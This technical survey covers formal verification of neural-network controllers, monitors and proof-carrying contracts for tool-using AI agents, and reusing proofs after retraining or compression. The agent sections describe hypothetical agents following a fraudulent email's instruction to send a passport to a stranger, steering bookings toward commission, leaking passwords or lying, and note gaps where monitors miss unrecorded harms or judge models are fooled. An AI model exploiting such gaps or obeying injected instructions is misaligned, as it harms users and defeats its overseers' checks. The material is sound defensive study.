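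Categorical inputs cause a different problem. If a network receives "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier that checks every number between them may report a counterexample at 0.97, a value that has no meaning. The engineer can require the input to be exactly 0 or 1, but each input restricted this way makes verification take much more computation.

Declaring the embedding function does not help with camera images. Engineers can write down how the software rescales each pixel, but this relates the network's inputs only to other pixels, while the requirement concerns a person on the road. How that person appears in the image depends on the light, the lens, the rain and the person's clothes, and nobody has an exact formula for this or for recovering the person from the pixels. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method is not easy to apply to vision and language, where correctness has no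 clear definition.

Labelled datasets can partly substitute for the missing formula. An engineer can require the network to give each photograph in a collection, and every image close to it, the label that a person chose for that photograph. If the labeller mistakes a pedestrian for a post, the specification requires the network to repeat the mistake on every nearby image. The photographs and the images close to them are also meant to represent all the images the network will encounter. As Cordeiro and colleagues note, that larger set usually has no precise definition, so nobody can prove that the collection covers it.

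### From a formula to a training loss

Networks trained only on data often fail even simple specifications, so developers also train them on the specification. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A logical formula is either true or false, so it does not show which small change to the weights would help. A *differentiable logic* turns the formula into a number that improves gradually as the network comes closer to satisfying it.

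In a logic called DL2, a loss of 0 means true. The loss for a ≤ b is max(a − b, 0), and the loss for "A and B" is the sum of the two losses. For the steering network, let t = s + 2c − p. If we ignore the difference between < and ≤, the requirement is that t ≤ 1.25 and −1.25 ≤ t, so the loss is

max(t − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − t, 0).

If t is 1.75, the loss is 0.5, and reducing t to 1.5 halves it. The training program looks for the permitted readings with the largest loss, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats.

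Some translations change the meaning of the formula. Łukasiewicz logic, which dates from long before machine learning, gives each statement a score from 0 (false) to 1 (true) and adds the scores of statements joined by "or", up to a maximum of 1. Suppose at least one of two outputs must be no greater than 1, and both are 3. The requirement is false. But under the definitions in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024), the statement 3 ≤ 1 scores

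1 − (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

The two halves add up to 1, so the requirement counts as completely true. Training would then have no reason to change either output.

Affeldt and colleagues used the theorem prover Rocq to check which logical laws survive in six differentiable logics. A logic is *sound* if every formula that it scores as completely true really is true, and likewise for false. The other columns concern the word "and":

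| Logic | Sound | "A and A" scores the same as A | Grouping does not matter | Improving one part improves the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | No | No | Yes | No |
| Yager | No | No | Yes | No |
| Product | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | Yes, without "not" | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL | Yes, without "not" | Yes | No | Yes |

Gödel logic scores "A and B" by taking the lower of the two scores. If A scores 0.2 and B improves from 0.6 to 0.9, the result stays at 0.2, so training does not reward the improvement. Product logic multiplies the scores, so the result rises from 0.12 to 0.18. But it scores "A and A" at 0.04 rather than 0.2, so repeating a requirement changes its score.

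No logic in the table can have "yes" in all of the last three columns, because earlier researchers proved that no single version of "and" satisfies all three laws. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) therefore use two versions in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. In product logic, one version takes the lower score and obeys the usual laws, while the other multiplies the scores and rewards gradual improvement. They also give proof rules for DL2 and a restricted form of STL, and have proved in Rocq that these rules are sound.

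Even with a sound logic, a loss of 0 on the inputs tried during training does not prove that the property holds for all other inputs. Daggitt and colleagues say that guaranteeing the property through training is an open problem. Vehicle therefore checks the trained network with Marabou, using queries generated from the original formula rather than from the loss. A poor choice of logic can waste training time or produce a network that fails verification, but it cannot make a false property pass.

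## Proving a system that contains a learned component

Marabou can prove that a steering network satisfies |s + 2c − p| < 1.25, but this does not prove that the car will stay on the road, which also depends on the wind, the sensors and the software that calls the network. Theorem provers are good for reasoning about physics over an unlimited time but cannot handle large networks, while network verifiers have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Engineers therefore split the proof between the two kinds of tool.

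### The composition rule

Daggitt and colleagues write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is a model of the physical surroundings. To show that the system has a safety property Φ, they choose a specification ψ for the network alone and prove two statements:

- ψ(N);
- for every function f, if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

A network verifier proves ψ(N) from the network's weights. A theorem prover proves the other statement, which does not mention the weights because f can be any function. Substituting N for f then gives Φ(W(S(N))).

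This is an application of *contracts*. A contract states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it then guarantees. The steering network may assume that both sensor readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, and it guarantees the inequality. The rest of the car relies on the inequality and must keep the readings in range. The readings stay in range only if the network steers well, and the contract covers the network's steering only while the readings are in range. Engineers can prove both guarantees by induction over time, without circularity, because each side relies only on what the other did earlier.

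The statement about every f resembles the law that refining a part refines the whole. ψ acts as an abstract component, and every network that satisfies it is a refinement. If a developer retrains N and gets N′, only ψ(N′) needs a new proof. For the car, this means two new Marabou queries, and the theorem about wind and sensors still holds.

However, the rule guarantees only that Φ still holds when the network is replaced. The old network may have steered smoothly while the new one jerks the wheel at every step, and both can satisfy ψ. Unlike CompCert's users, engineers here have to choose Φ in advance and find a ψ that is strong enough to imply it but weak enough for a network to satisfy.

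### A car in a crosswind

In the crosswind example, the right ψ follows from a short calculation. Earlier researchers had proved a hand-written controller safe for this problem, and Daggitt and colleagues put a network in its place. Their model moves in steps. At each step:

- the wind's sideways push changes by d, which is at most 1 metre per step in either direction;
- the car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the push of the wind;
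- the sensor measures the new position with an error of at most 0.25 metres;
- the network receives the new reading c and the previous reading p, and the software adds its output s to the car's sideways velocity.

Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be three successive positions, measured from the centre of the road, and let e₀ and e₁ be the sensor errors at x₀ and x₁. Between x₀ and x₁, the car's velocity and the wind together moved it by x₁ − x₀. Before the next move, the network changes the velocity by s and the wind changes by d, so

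x₂ = x₁ + (x₁ − x₀) + s + d.

Let r = s + 2c − p be the controller's slack, which ψ keeps below 1.25 in size. Since c = x₁ + e₁ and p = x₀ + e₀, the network's output is

s = r − 2(x₁ + e₁) + (x₀ + e₀).

When we substitute this into the equation for x₂, the old positions cancel out:

x₂ = d − 2e₁ + e₀ + r.

The size of x₂ is therefore below 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The road is six metres wide, so the car is still on it. The next reading is within 3.25 metres of the centre, as ψ requires, so the same argument applies to the next step. If the car starts in the centre with no sideways velocity and no wind, its first move is at most 1 metre, so by induction it never leaves the road.

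Suppose the car has drifted from 1 metre to 2 metres off centre and the sensor is exact. A controller with no slack would return 1 − 4 = −3, which changes the drift from +1 to −2 and brings the car back to the centre, apart from the effect of any change in the wind. A network that returned −2 would leave the car about 1 metre off centre. Its slack is 1, which ψ allows.

The number 1.25 comes from the same calculation. Wind and sensor errors can use up 1.75 of the 3 metres on either side, which leaves 1.25 for the network's imprecision. If the sensor's error could reach 0.5 metres, wind and sensor errors could use up 2.5. The network's imprecision would then have to stay within 0.5 for readings up to 3.5 metres. A new sensor can therefore require new proofs of both halves, whereas retraining affects only the network's half. The theorem does not apply if the wind ever changes by 2 metres per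 step.

### Four theorem provers and an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and the industrial prover Imandra. Automated tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together could not have proved it, because they rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. Earlier researchers had combined the two kinds of proof, but they connected them with a pen-and-paper argument. With Vehicle, both proofs start from the same text of ψ, which makes a mismatch between them less likely.

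Supporting each of the four provers took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in the Vehicle compiler, compared with more than 60,000 for the links to training and verification tools. Agda has no standard implementation of real numbers, so the Agda proof uses fractions instead, which is sound only if the network avoids operations such as tanh. Only the Agda and Rocq versions of the proof can detect a changed network file, so an engineer who swaps the network in an Isabelle or Imandra proof must remember to verify the new one.

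The team's larger example is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. Φ says that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. After a single dose D, the model gives the concentration at time t as

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

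where V is the volume of blood, kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. For the network, ψ requires that

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

If the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and the blood already contains 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak. This restriction is enough to prove Φ, provided the device waits until the previous dose has peaked. After that, the contribution of earlier doses can only fall, and the new dose never contributes more than its peak. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The proof took about 1,200 lines of Rocq, much of it about derivatives and maxima.

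Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output, and verified it with Marabou. They believe the result is the first of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover. The Rocq proof holds for any positive, unequal rates kₐ and kₑ, but the Marabou check covers only particular values. A patient with different rates needs a new Marabou run but no new Rocq proof, so the composition rule also helps when the surroundings vary within the range the theorem covers.

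The guarantee is still far from what a hospital would need. The model treats the body as a single volume of blood and gives the network the exact concentration, without the sensor errors that the crosswind model includes. ψ covers only temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees, so it excludes a patient with a fever of 41. It also doesn't require the treatment to work, since a network that always prescribed a dose of zero would satisfy it.

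### Two networks that failed

Splitting the proof does not make the part about the network easy. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studies a car that follows another in a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for *hybrid systems*, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In the paper's model, the controller runs at least once every T seconds, and the car in front may change its acceleration at any moment, within physical limits.

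The team proved that no collision ever happens if the controller stays within a *control envelope*, a set of permitted actions. Let x and v be the car's position and speed, and x_f and v_f those of the car in front. Let b be the braking rate that the car can always achieve, B the hardest braking of the car in front, and L the length of a car. The car can still stop in time if

x + v²/(2b) + L < x_f + v_f²/(2B).

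The two sides compare where the cars would come to rest if both braked now. A controller that wants to use acceleration a until its next decision, up to T seconds later, needs an additional distance of

(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2).

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and T is one second. The gap between them must exceed 30 metres for the car behind to hold its speed, and 65 metres for it to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared.

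The network scores three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate), and the software takes the one with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller of this form, limited to safe actions, refines the general one, so the collision theorem also applies to it. They still had to prove ψ, which requires the network to choose an action that the envelope permits whenever the car can still stop in time. This formula contains squares of speeds, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so they used NCubeV, which was built to handle them.

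Both networks they trained failed. NCubeV listed all the regions of inputs that violated ψ, and the team then simulated journeys starting from an example in each region:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions that violate ψ | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Simulated crashes in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes when the car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

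The simulations started from known failures, so the crash counts are not accident rates. The second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and its training included many emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without crashing, so a developer who relied on testing would probably have accepted it.

Some of the trouble came from differences between the simulator and the model. The cars in the simulator rarely braked hard, so the first network had little chance to learn how to respond. By default, the simulator's "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. If the car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, the command set the target to 15 and the car sped up. The team replaced this command before training, because otherwise their theorem would not have applied to the simulated car. They also found 221 cases in which the second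 network's car crashed even though it braked at once, which the theorem rules out. The simulator had computed the motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps.

The collision theorem does not depend on either network. If a later network passes the check, the theorem applies to it without a new proof about the road.

### Assuming nothing about the network

When no available network satisfies ψ, engineers can weaken ψ and have the surrounding software guarantee more. If they weaken ψ until every function satisfies it, ψ(N) needs no proof, but the theorem prover has to show that Φ(W(S(f))) holds for every function f. seL4's theorems have this form because they hold regardless of what user programs do.

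*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) describes the *Simplex architecture*, a standard way to build software with a learned component. It combines an advanced controller, such as a neural network, with a simple baseline controller that engineers can prove safe. A decision module monitors the state of the system and switches between the two controllers.

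For the proof, engineers choose a set G of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe. In the motorway example, G contains the states in which the car can still stop in time. They must then prove that:

- every state in G is safe, and the system starts in G;
- from any state in G, the baseline controller keeps the system in G;
- the decision module leaves the advanced controller in charge only while nothing it could do would take the system out of G before the module can switch.

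None of these mentions the network, so a developer can retrain or replace it without proving anything again.

A *shield* also blocks unsafe actions but leaves more of the decision to the network. A simple monitor replaces an unsafe action with the baseline controller's choice, whereas a shield can take the safe action that the network ranks highest. Prebet and colleagues tried both on their first network, which had failed verification. When the car in front braked hard, the unprotected network crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. Adding either the monitor or the shield made it safe to use. It never crashed, and its average reward in the simulator rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The shield also matched the best reward in ordinary traffic, so a good shield may reduce performance only slightly, at least in this simulator.

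Verification still has advantages because a verified network needs no monitor while it runs, and some systems have no obvious fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop as a car usually can.

### Pulling over onto the hard shoulder

Kobayashi and colleagues used Event-B to prove a Simplex design for a vehicle that has to change lanes and stop on the hard shoulder. They started from *responsibility-sensitive safety*, which gives each traffic situation a condition to maintain and a response for when that condition is about to fail. In the last stage, the vehicle is on the shoulder and must stop at a target. The condition is D ≥ v²/(2b), where D is the remaining distance, v is the speed and b is the comfortable braking rate.

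The team built up the design in three models, each refining the one before:

- In the most abstract model, the vehicle moves and somehow still satisfies the condition.
- The next model separates the learned controller, the baseline controller and the decision module, and adds the rule for switching.
- The last model describes the baseline controller's response exactly. It holds the current speed for D/v − v/(2b) seconds and then brakes for v/b seconds.

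At 20 metres per second, with 110 metres to go and a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, the baseline controller would hold its speed for 3 seconds, covering 60 metres. It would then brake for 5 seconds over the remaining 50 metres.

The switching rule was the difficult part. The learned controller may remain active only if the condition would still hold after two control cycles at full acceleration. Checking one cycle ahead is not enough, because the learned controller is still active during the cycle in which the module triggers the switch. The team discovered this by attempting the proof, much as Abrial found the missing guards for his bridge.

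This rule determines how much performance the design gives up. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and each cycle lasts one second. From 20 metres per second, two cycles of full acceleration cover 44 metres and raise the speed to 24, and braking from there takes another 72 metres. The baseline controller therefore takes over from the learned one when less than 116 metres remain, although the vehicle could stop in 50. With cycles of a tenth of a second, the takeover distance falls to about 56 metres. Faster monitoring and tighter limits on what the learned controller can do both reduce the performance loss. Passengers may also have a slower or less comfortable ride after the takeover, because engineers design the baseline controller only for safety and for reaching the target.

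The design assumes that the vehicle, under the learned controller, stays within its maximum acceleration and the speed limit. Physics guarantees the first, but an engineer would need to add a separate limiter to enforce the second. The models also assume that other vehicles hold a constant speed and that the sensors make no errors, although Kobayashi and colleagues suggest safety margins to allow for them. The KeYmaera X model lets the car in front brake at any time, so it covers emergencies that these models leave out. The team had to complete all their Event-B proofs by hand, because the Event-B tools offer little automation for real numbers.

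### Tool calls as events

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails or making payments. A program can inspect the name and arguments of each tool call before the call runs, just as a decision module can check a vehicle's speed. It can't check the quality of the agent's writing in this way, because nobody can write a formula for a good reply to an angry customer.

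Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, set out a research agenda for programming-language specialists on this basis. They treat a run of an agent as a log of events and write specifications over the log. Many of their examples are ordinary trace properties:

- an agent may delete a file only if it owns the file;
- a sub-agent never receives a permission that its parent lacks;
- the total cost of all tool calls stays within a budget;
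- an agent retrieves a customer's order only after authenticating that customer.

A *runtime monitor* can enforce these rules by keeping a record of the facts established so far and blocking any call that would break a rule. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent looks up order 4821, checks the returns policy and tries to issue a refund of 127. The rule allows a refund only after the shop has received the returned goods, but the record shows that the customer has not sent them back. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent instead asks for confirmation of the return.

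Other requirements on the list need stronger methods. For example, an agent's output should not depend on text from an untrusted web page. Checking this requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if the page had been different. The requirement is therefore a hyperproperty, and a monitor that observes a single run cannot check it directly. A bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state also concerns more than one run.

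Even for trace properties, enforcing the rules correctly does not show that the rules prevent harm. If a shop limits each purchase to £500, its agent could still spend £50,000 by making a hundred purchases. Proving that the permitted calls cannot lead to harm requires a model of what each tool does.

### A proof with every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, make the agent supply that proof, one call at a time. Their contracts are agreements between the people who use an agent and those who provide it. A contract contains a condition C that must hold at every moment, such as "total spending is at most 2,000 euros". Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. The agent sees only part of the state, its view. Before a call with input i can run, the agent must prove that for every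 active state s that satisfies C and matches its view:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′;
- C(s′) holds for every s′ such that D(i, s, s′).

The first condition, like Event-B's feasibility obligation, prevents the agent from getting approval for a call that the model does not cover. The second is invariant preservation, as in Event-B, except that the agent proves it during the run for the specific call it wants to make. A program called the Airlock constructs the formula to be proved, checks the agent's proof, and runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

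Suppose the agent has spent 1,850 euros and wants to book a room for 140. If the tool's model allows for a hotel fee of up to 15 euros, the proof fails because the total could reach 2,005. The agent can then look for a cheaper room or another hotel. It still chooses its own strategy, and nobody has to work out in advance which sequences of payments are safe.

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip and a visa. The contract limits spending, requires each hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the family's passport to go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and it tries to send the passport to a stranger, as instructed in a fraudulent email. Both calls fail because no valid proof exists, so the Airlock does not need to detect the conflict of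 interest or the fraud.

The design resembles Simplex, with the agent as the advanced controller. Because prices can change and deadlines can pass while the agent looks for a proof, the Airlock runs its own control steps in the meantime. These steps keep the contract satisfied and can end it with a refund. A proof must remain valid after a stated number of these steps.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem assumes that:

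- the proof checker is sound;
- the tool models cover everything that can happen during a call, including changes from outside;
- the control steps preserve C, and the first one starts the contract in a state that satisfies it;
- the Airlock runs as described.

The agent must also have no other way to act on what the contract protects, so the team runs it in a sandbox. A developer can then retrain or replace the language model without a new proof, but a change to a tool may require one. If a payment company introduces a new fee, for example, the old model of the payment tool may be wrong, and the proofs that relied on it may no longer hold.

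Performance suffers because an agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot act. Ciliberto and colleagues hope that AI theorem provers and reusable lemmas will make most proofs routine, but they do not measure how much useful work agents complete under such contracts, leaving that to future work.

### Harm outside the record

The contract C describes the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its money and its passport. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore need two more assumptions to reach a conclusion about the world: the records must remain accurate, and records that satisfy C must imply that the world is safe. A hotel can cancel a room after confirming it, leaving the family without a room even though it's still true that the hotel confirmed the booking. The contract may also leave something out. For example, an agent could book a flight and a hotel for different weeks, even if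 each booking meets every condition.

The choice of events creates similar gaps. Barke and Murali consider a rule under which an agent may reply to an email after reading it. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies still obeys the rule if password leaks are not among the recorded events. A safer policy forbids every action that the specification does not explicitly allow, though it also blocks some harmless ones. The log can also be ambiguous. Suppose an agent must release a file before anyone else can acquire it, and it lends the file to a sub-agent. One reasonable way to record this satisfies the rule and another violates it. The translation from real actions to events therefore needs its own precise definition.

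The text that an agent writes is even harder to verify. A contract can restrict who receives an email and which documents go with it, but the agent may still lie to a permitted recipient. If the language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, even though the Airlock checks every tool call. Developers can ask another model to judge a text and record its verdict as a fact, as the travel contract does for hotel ratings. The proof then guarantees that the recorded rating is at least 7, but a cleverly written description may get a hotel a rating it doesn't deserve.

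Barke and Murali add that some harms cannot be stated formally, such as producing images that a particular culture would find too graphic. For a chatbot without tools, almost everything that could go wrong is of this kind. A developer could treat each reply as an event and require a classifier to judge that it contains no instructions for making a weapon. A monitor could enforce this precise specification perfectly, but that would guarantee only that the classifier had approved every reply.

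## Keeping a guarantee when a network is retrained, compressed or exported

A developer who replaces the steering network can keep the theorem about wind and sensors, but has to prove that the new network satisfies the specification ψ. Developers replace networks often. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, says that medicine lacks statistical tools that support retraining as new patient data arrive while keeping evaluation rigorous. How much of an old proof a developer can keep depends on how each development step changes the function that the network computes.

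### What each step does to the function

| Step | What the developer does | Relation to the version before |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusts every weight, starting from random values | None worth preserving, since the untrained network does nothing useful |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the weights again on new examples | Different on purpose for some inputs, and perhaps by accident for others |
| Pruning | Removes weights or whole neurons | Roughly the same; exactly the same if the removed neurons never respond to a permitted input |
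| Quantisation | Stores the weights with fewer digits | Roughly the same, with a known limit on the change in each weight |
| Export | Converts the network to a format such as ONNX | Meant to be the same |
| Running | Carries out the arithmetic on a particular chip | The same apart from rounding, which can differ between machines |

An ordinary network refines its predecessor only if it gives identical outputs, so at most exact pruning and a correct export count as refinements.

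A network can become harder to verify even when the function it computes stays the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ReluSplitter that rewrites networks in this way. On a benchmark of 120 original and rewritten cases, the two best verifiers solved every case, but PyRAT solved only 78 per cent. If a fresh proof for the rewritten network would take too long, a proof that the two networks are equivalent could carry the old result over.

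### How a verifier proves a bound

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how a verifier rules out every counterexample. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, 0.94x)
- y = 10h₁ − 10h₂.

The function max(0, ·) is a *ReLU*, the most common kind of neuron in verification benchmarks. The requirement is y ≤ 0.8.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes a range for each neuron in turn. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.94, so y is at most 10 × 1 − 10 × 0 = 10. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, although both depend on the same x and can't take those values together.

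Better verifiers keep each bound as a formula in x. On this range, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, and h₂ ≥ 0.94αx for any α between 0 and 1. Therefore

y ≤ 5 + (5 − 9.4α)x.

With α close to 0.53, the second term vanishes and y ≤ 5. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, searches for good values of α automatically. Other verifiers use *zonotopes*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each by any amount between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a direction, so the verifier does not treat them as independent.

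A bound of 5 is still too weak, so the verifier *branches*, or splits the problem into cases. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and y = 10x − 9.4x = 0.6x, which is at most 0.6. If x < 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. The requirement holds in both cases, with at least 0.2 to spare.

### Why the search can take so long

Verifying a network may require checking up to 2ⁿ cases, where n is the number of neurons that could be on or off. Good bounds settle most cases early, but no known method is fast for every network. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check, but a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

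The proof of this translates logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Solving a puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. For the clause "A or not B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, B − A − C) gives 1 for the single combination that breaks the clause and 0 for the other seven. With one such neuron per clause, the network can count the broken clauses, and two more neurons per variable check that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The count can then reach 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

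An NP-complete problem can still have easy cases. The 2026 competition included 100 of these translated puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all.

### A change of 0.04 in one weight

Suppose the developer quantises the two-neuron network by rounding each weight to one decimal place. The weights 1 and 10 stay the same, and 0.94 becomes 0.9. At x = 1, the new output is 10 − 9 = 1, which violates the requirement. The next layer multiplied the rounding error of 0.04 by ten, which raised the output from 0.6 to 1.

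The original network computes the same function as y = 0.6 × max(0, x), which needs only one neuron. Interval bounds prove that y ≤ 0.6 for the one-neuron version without any branching, and rounding to one decimal place leaves it unchanged. Whether a guarantee still holds after compression therefore depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. When large weights nearly cancel, rounding can easily break the guarantee, and the guarantee is also harder to prove.

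### Building the property into the network

Some properties can hold by design for every version of a network. For example, an engineer can make a ReLU network monotonic by forbidding negative weights. This works because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, and neither does a sum of such outputs with non-negative weights. Retraining preserves the property if the training program resets every negative weight to zero. Quantisation also preserves it, because rounding never turns a positive weight negative.

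The guarantee restricts what the network can learn. With ReLUs and no negative weights, the slope can only stay the same or increase, so modeling a credit score that levels off at high incomes requires a different network design. But networks without such a constraint may not be monotonic. The 2026 competition had a benchmark of 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks, and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

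Engineers can also limit a network's *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. They usually bound each layer and combine the results. For the original two-neuron network, this gives 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.94 = 19.4, although the steepest slope is only 0.6. To get a useful guarantee, they have to keep the weights small enough that even this overestimate is low. Every version they train under the constraint then has the guarantee without a new proof.

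This method is poorly suited to language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the method's estimates become more pessimistic with each layer, and that distances between the vectors inside a model are not distances between texts. A tight limit also prevents the model from attending to one word and ignoring the others, which it must do to follow an algorithm.

*Certified training* handles a wider range of functions but gives a weaker guarantee, so a verifier still has to check the trained network. At every training step, the program computes interval bounds and adds a penalty if they violate the requirement. The original two-neuron network has an interval bound of 10, so the penalty could be 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to shrink the large weights that cancel each other out, which moves the network towards the sturdy one-neuron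 version.

Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a variant of this method. In the table, "proved" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change to the pixels alters the label. The time limit was 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Right label | Proved | Out of time |
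|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 brightness levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Protecting a network against larger changes greatly reduces its accuracy. The wide network labels more images correctly than the standard one, but fewer of its labels come with a proof, and the verifier ran out of time on it twice as often. Across all six networks in the study, the verifier failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks. At 1,000 seconds each, those checks took about 35 days of computing without producing an answer, and a developer who retrained the networks would need about as much computing again. The guarantee also covers only small changes to each pixel, while *Science of Safe AI* notes that real disturbances come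 from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

### Reusing the old proof

When a verifier proves a property by branching, much of what it finds is the list of cases to check. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that uses a network's original proof to speed up proving the same property after the network is updated. IVAN is designed for quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning, which usually change the weights only slightly.

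Suppose fine-tuning changes 0.94 to 0.93 in the two-neuron network. A verifier that reuses the old proof can go straight to the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0. The first gives y = 0.7x, which is at most 0.7, and the second gives 0, so the property holds and the verifier doesn't need to search. If the weight had changed to 0.9 instead, the verifier would have found the counterexample x = 1 in the first case. Reusing a list of cases that no longer fits the network wastes time, but it can't make a false property pass, because the verifier checks every case again.

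*Proof transfer* stores a condition from the middle of the network instead. In the example, y ≤ 0.8 follows from h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.08. If a developer changes only the first layer, the verifier just has to check that condition. The condition holds with 0.93, where h₁ − h₂ is at most 0.07, but fails with 0.9, where h₁ − h₂ can reach 0.1. This applies the composition rule inside a network, with the stored condition as the contract between its layers.

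Reusing an old proof matters less when a new one takes little time. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. For networks this small, a developer can prove everything again after each change. For Kaulen's image classifiers, saving even part of the work would be valuable. General improvements to verifiers also help. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a new way of discarding settled regions cut α,β-CROWN's running time by more than half on problems about the stability of controllers.

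Compression can also make a proof possible. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, mostly failed to verify networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections within ten minutes of processor time. Removing whole neurons allowed some of the verifiers to verify every network in the study. Removing single connections helped only for small networks and heavy pruning, such as removing 90 per cent of the weights. Pruning before verification therefore makes sense.

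### Bounding the difference between two versions

A developer can also prove that the new network behaves much like the old one. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish two forms of this *equivalence*. Either the networks' outputs may differ by at most a fixed amount, or both networks must choose the same class. Each form can be required for all inputs or only for those near particular inputs.

Bounding each network separately works badly. For the change from 0.94 to 0.93, interval bounds place the old output between −9.4 and 10 and the new one between −9.3 and 10, so they allow the two to differ by 19.4. *Differential verification* follows the difference through both networks together:

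- The first neuron is the same in both, so it contributes nothing.
- The inputs to the second neuron differ by 0.01x, which is at most 0.01 in size.
- A ReLU never widens a gap, so the second neuron's outputs also differ by at most 0.01.
- The last layer multiplies this by 10, so the final outputs differ by at most 0.1.

Since the old output never exceeded 0.6, the new one cannot exceed 0.7. The same bound preserves every other property that the old network satisfied by a large enough margin. If Marabou had proved that the steering network keeps |s + 2c − p| below 1, any successor whose output differs by at most 0.2 would still satisfy the limit of 1.25. For a classifier, if no score changes by more than δ, the label stays the same wherever the top score exceeded the second-highest by more than 2δ.

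An engineer can chain any number of refinements and keep the guarantee, but under this relation the differences add up. The example has a margin of 0.2, which covers two changes of 0.1. A third change, to 0.91, gives a maximum output of 0.9 and breaks the requirement. The developer then has to verify the current network from scratch to find out how much margin is left. The method also suits compression better than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to produce large differences on some inputs.

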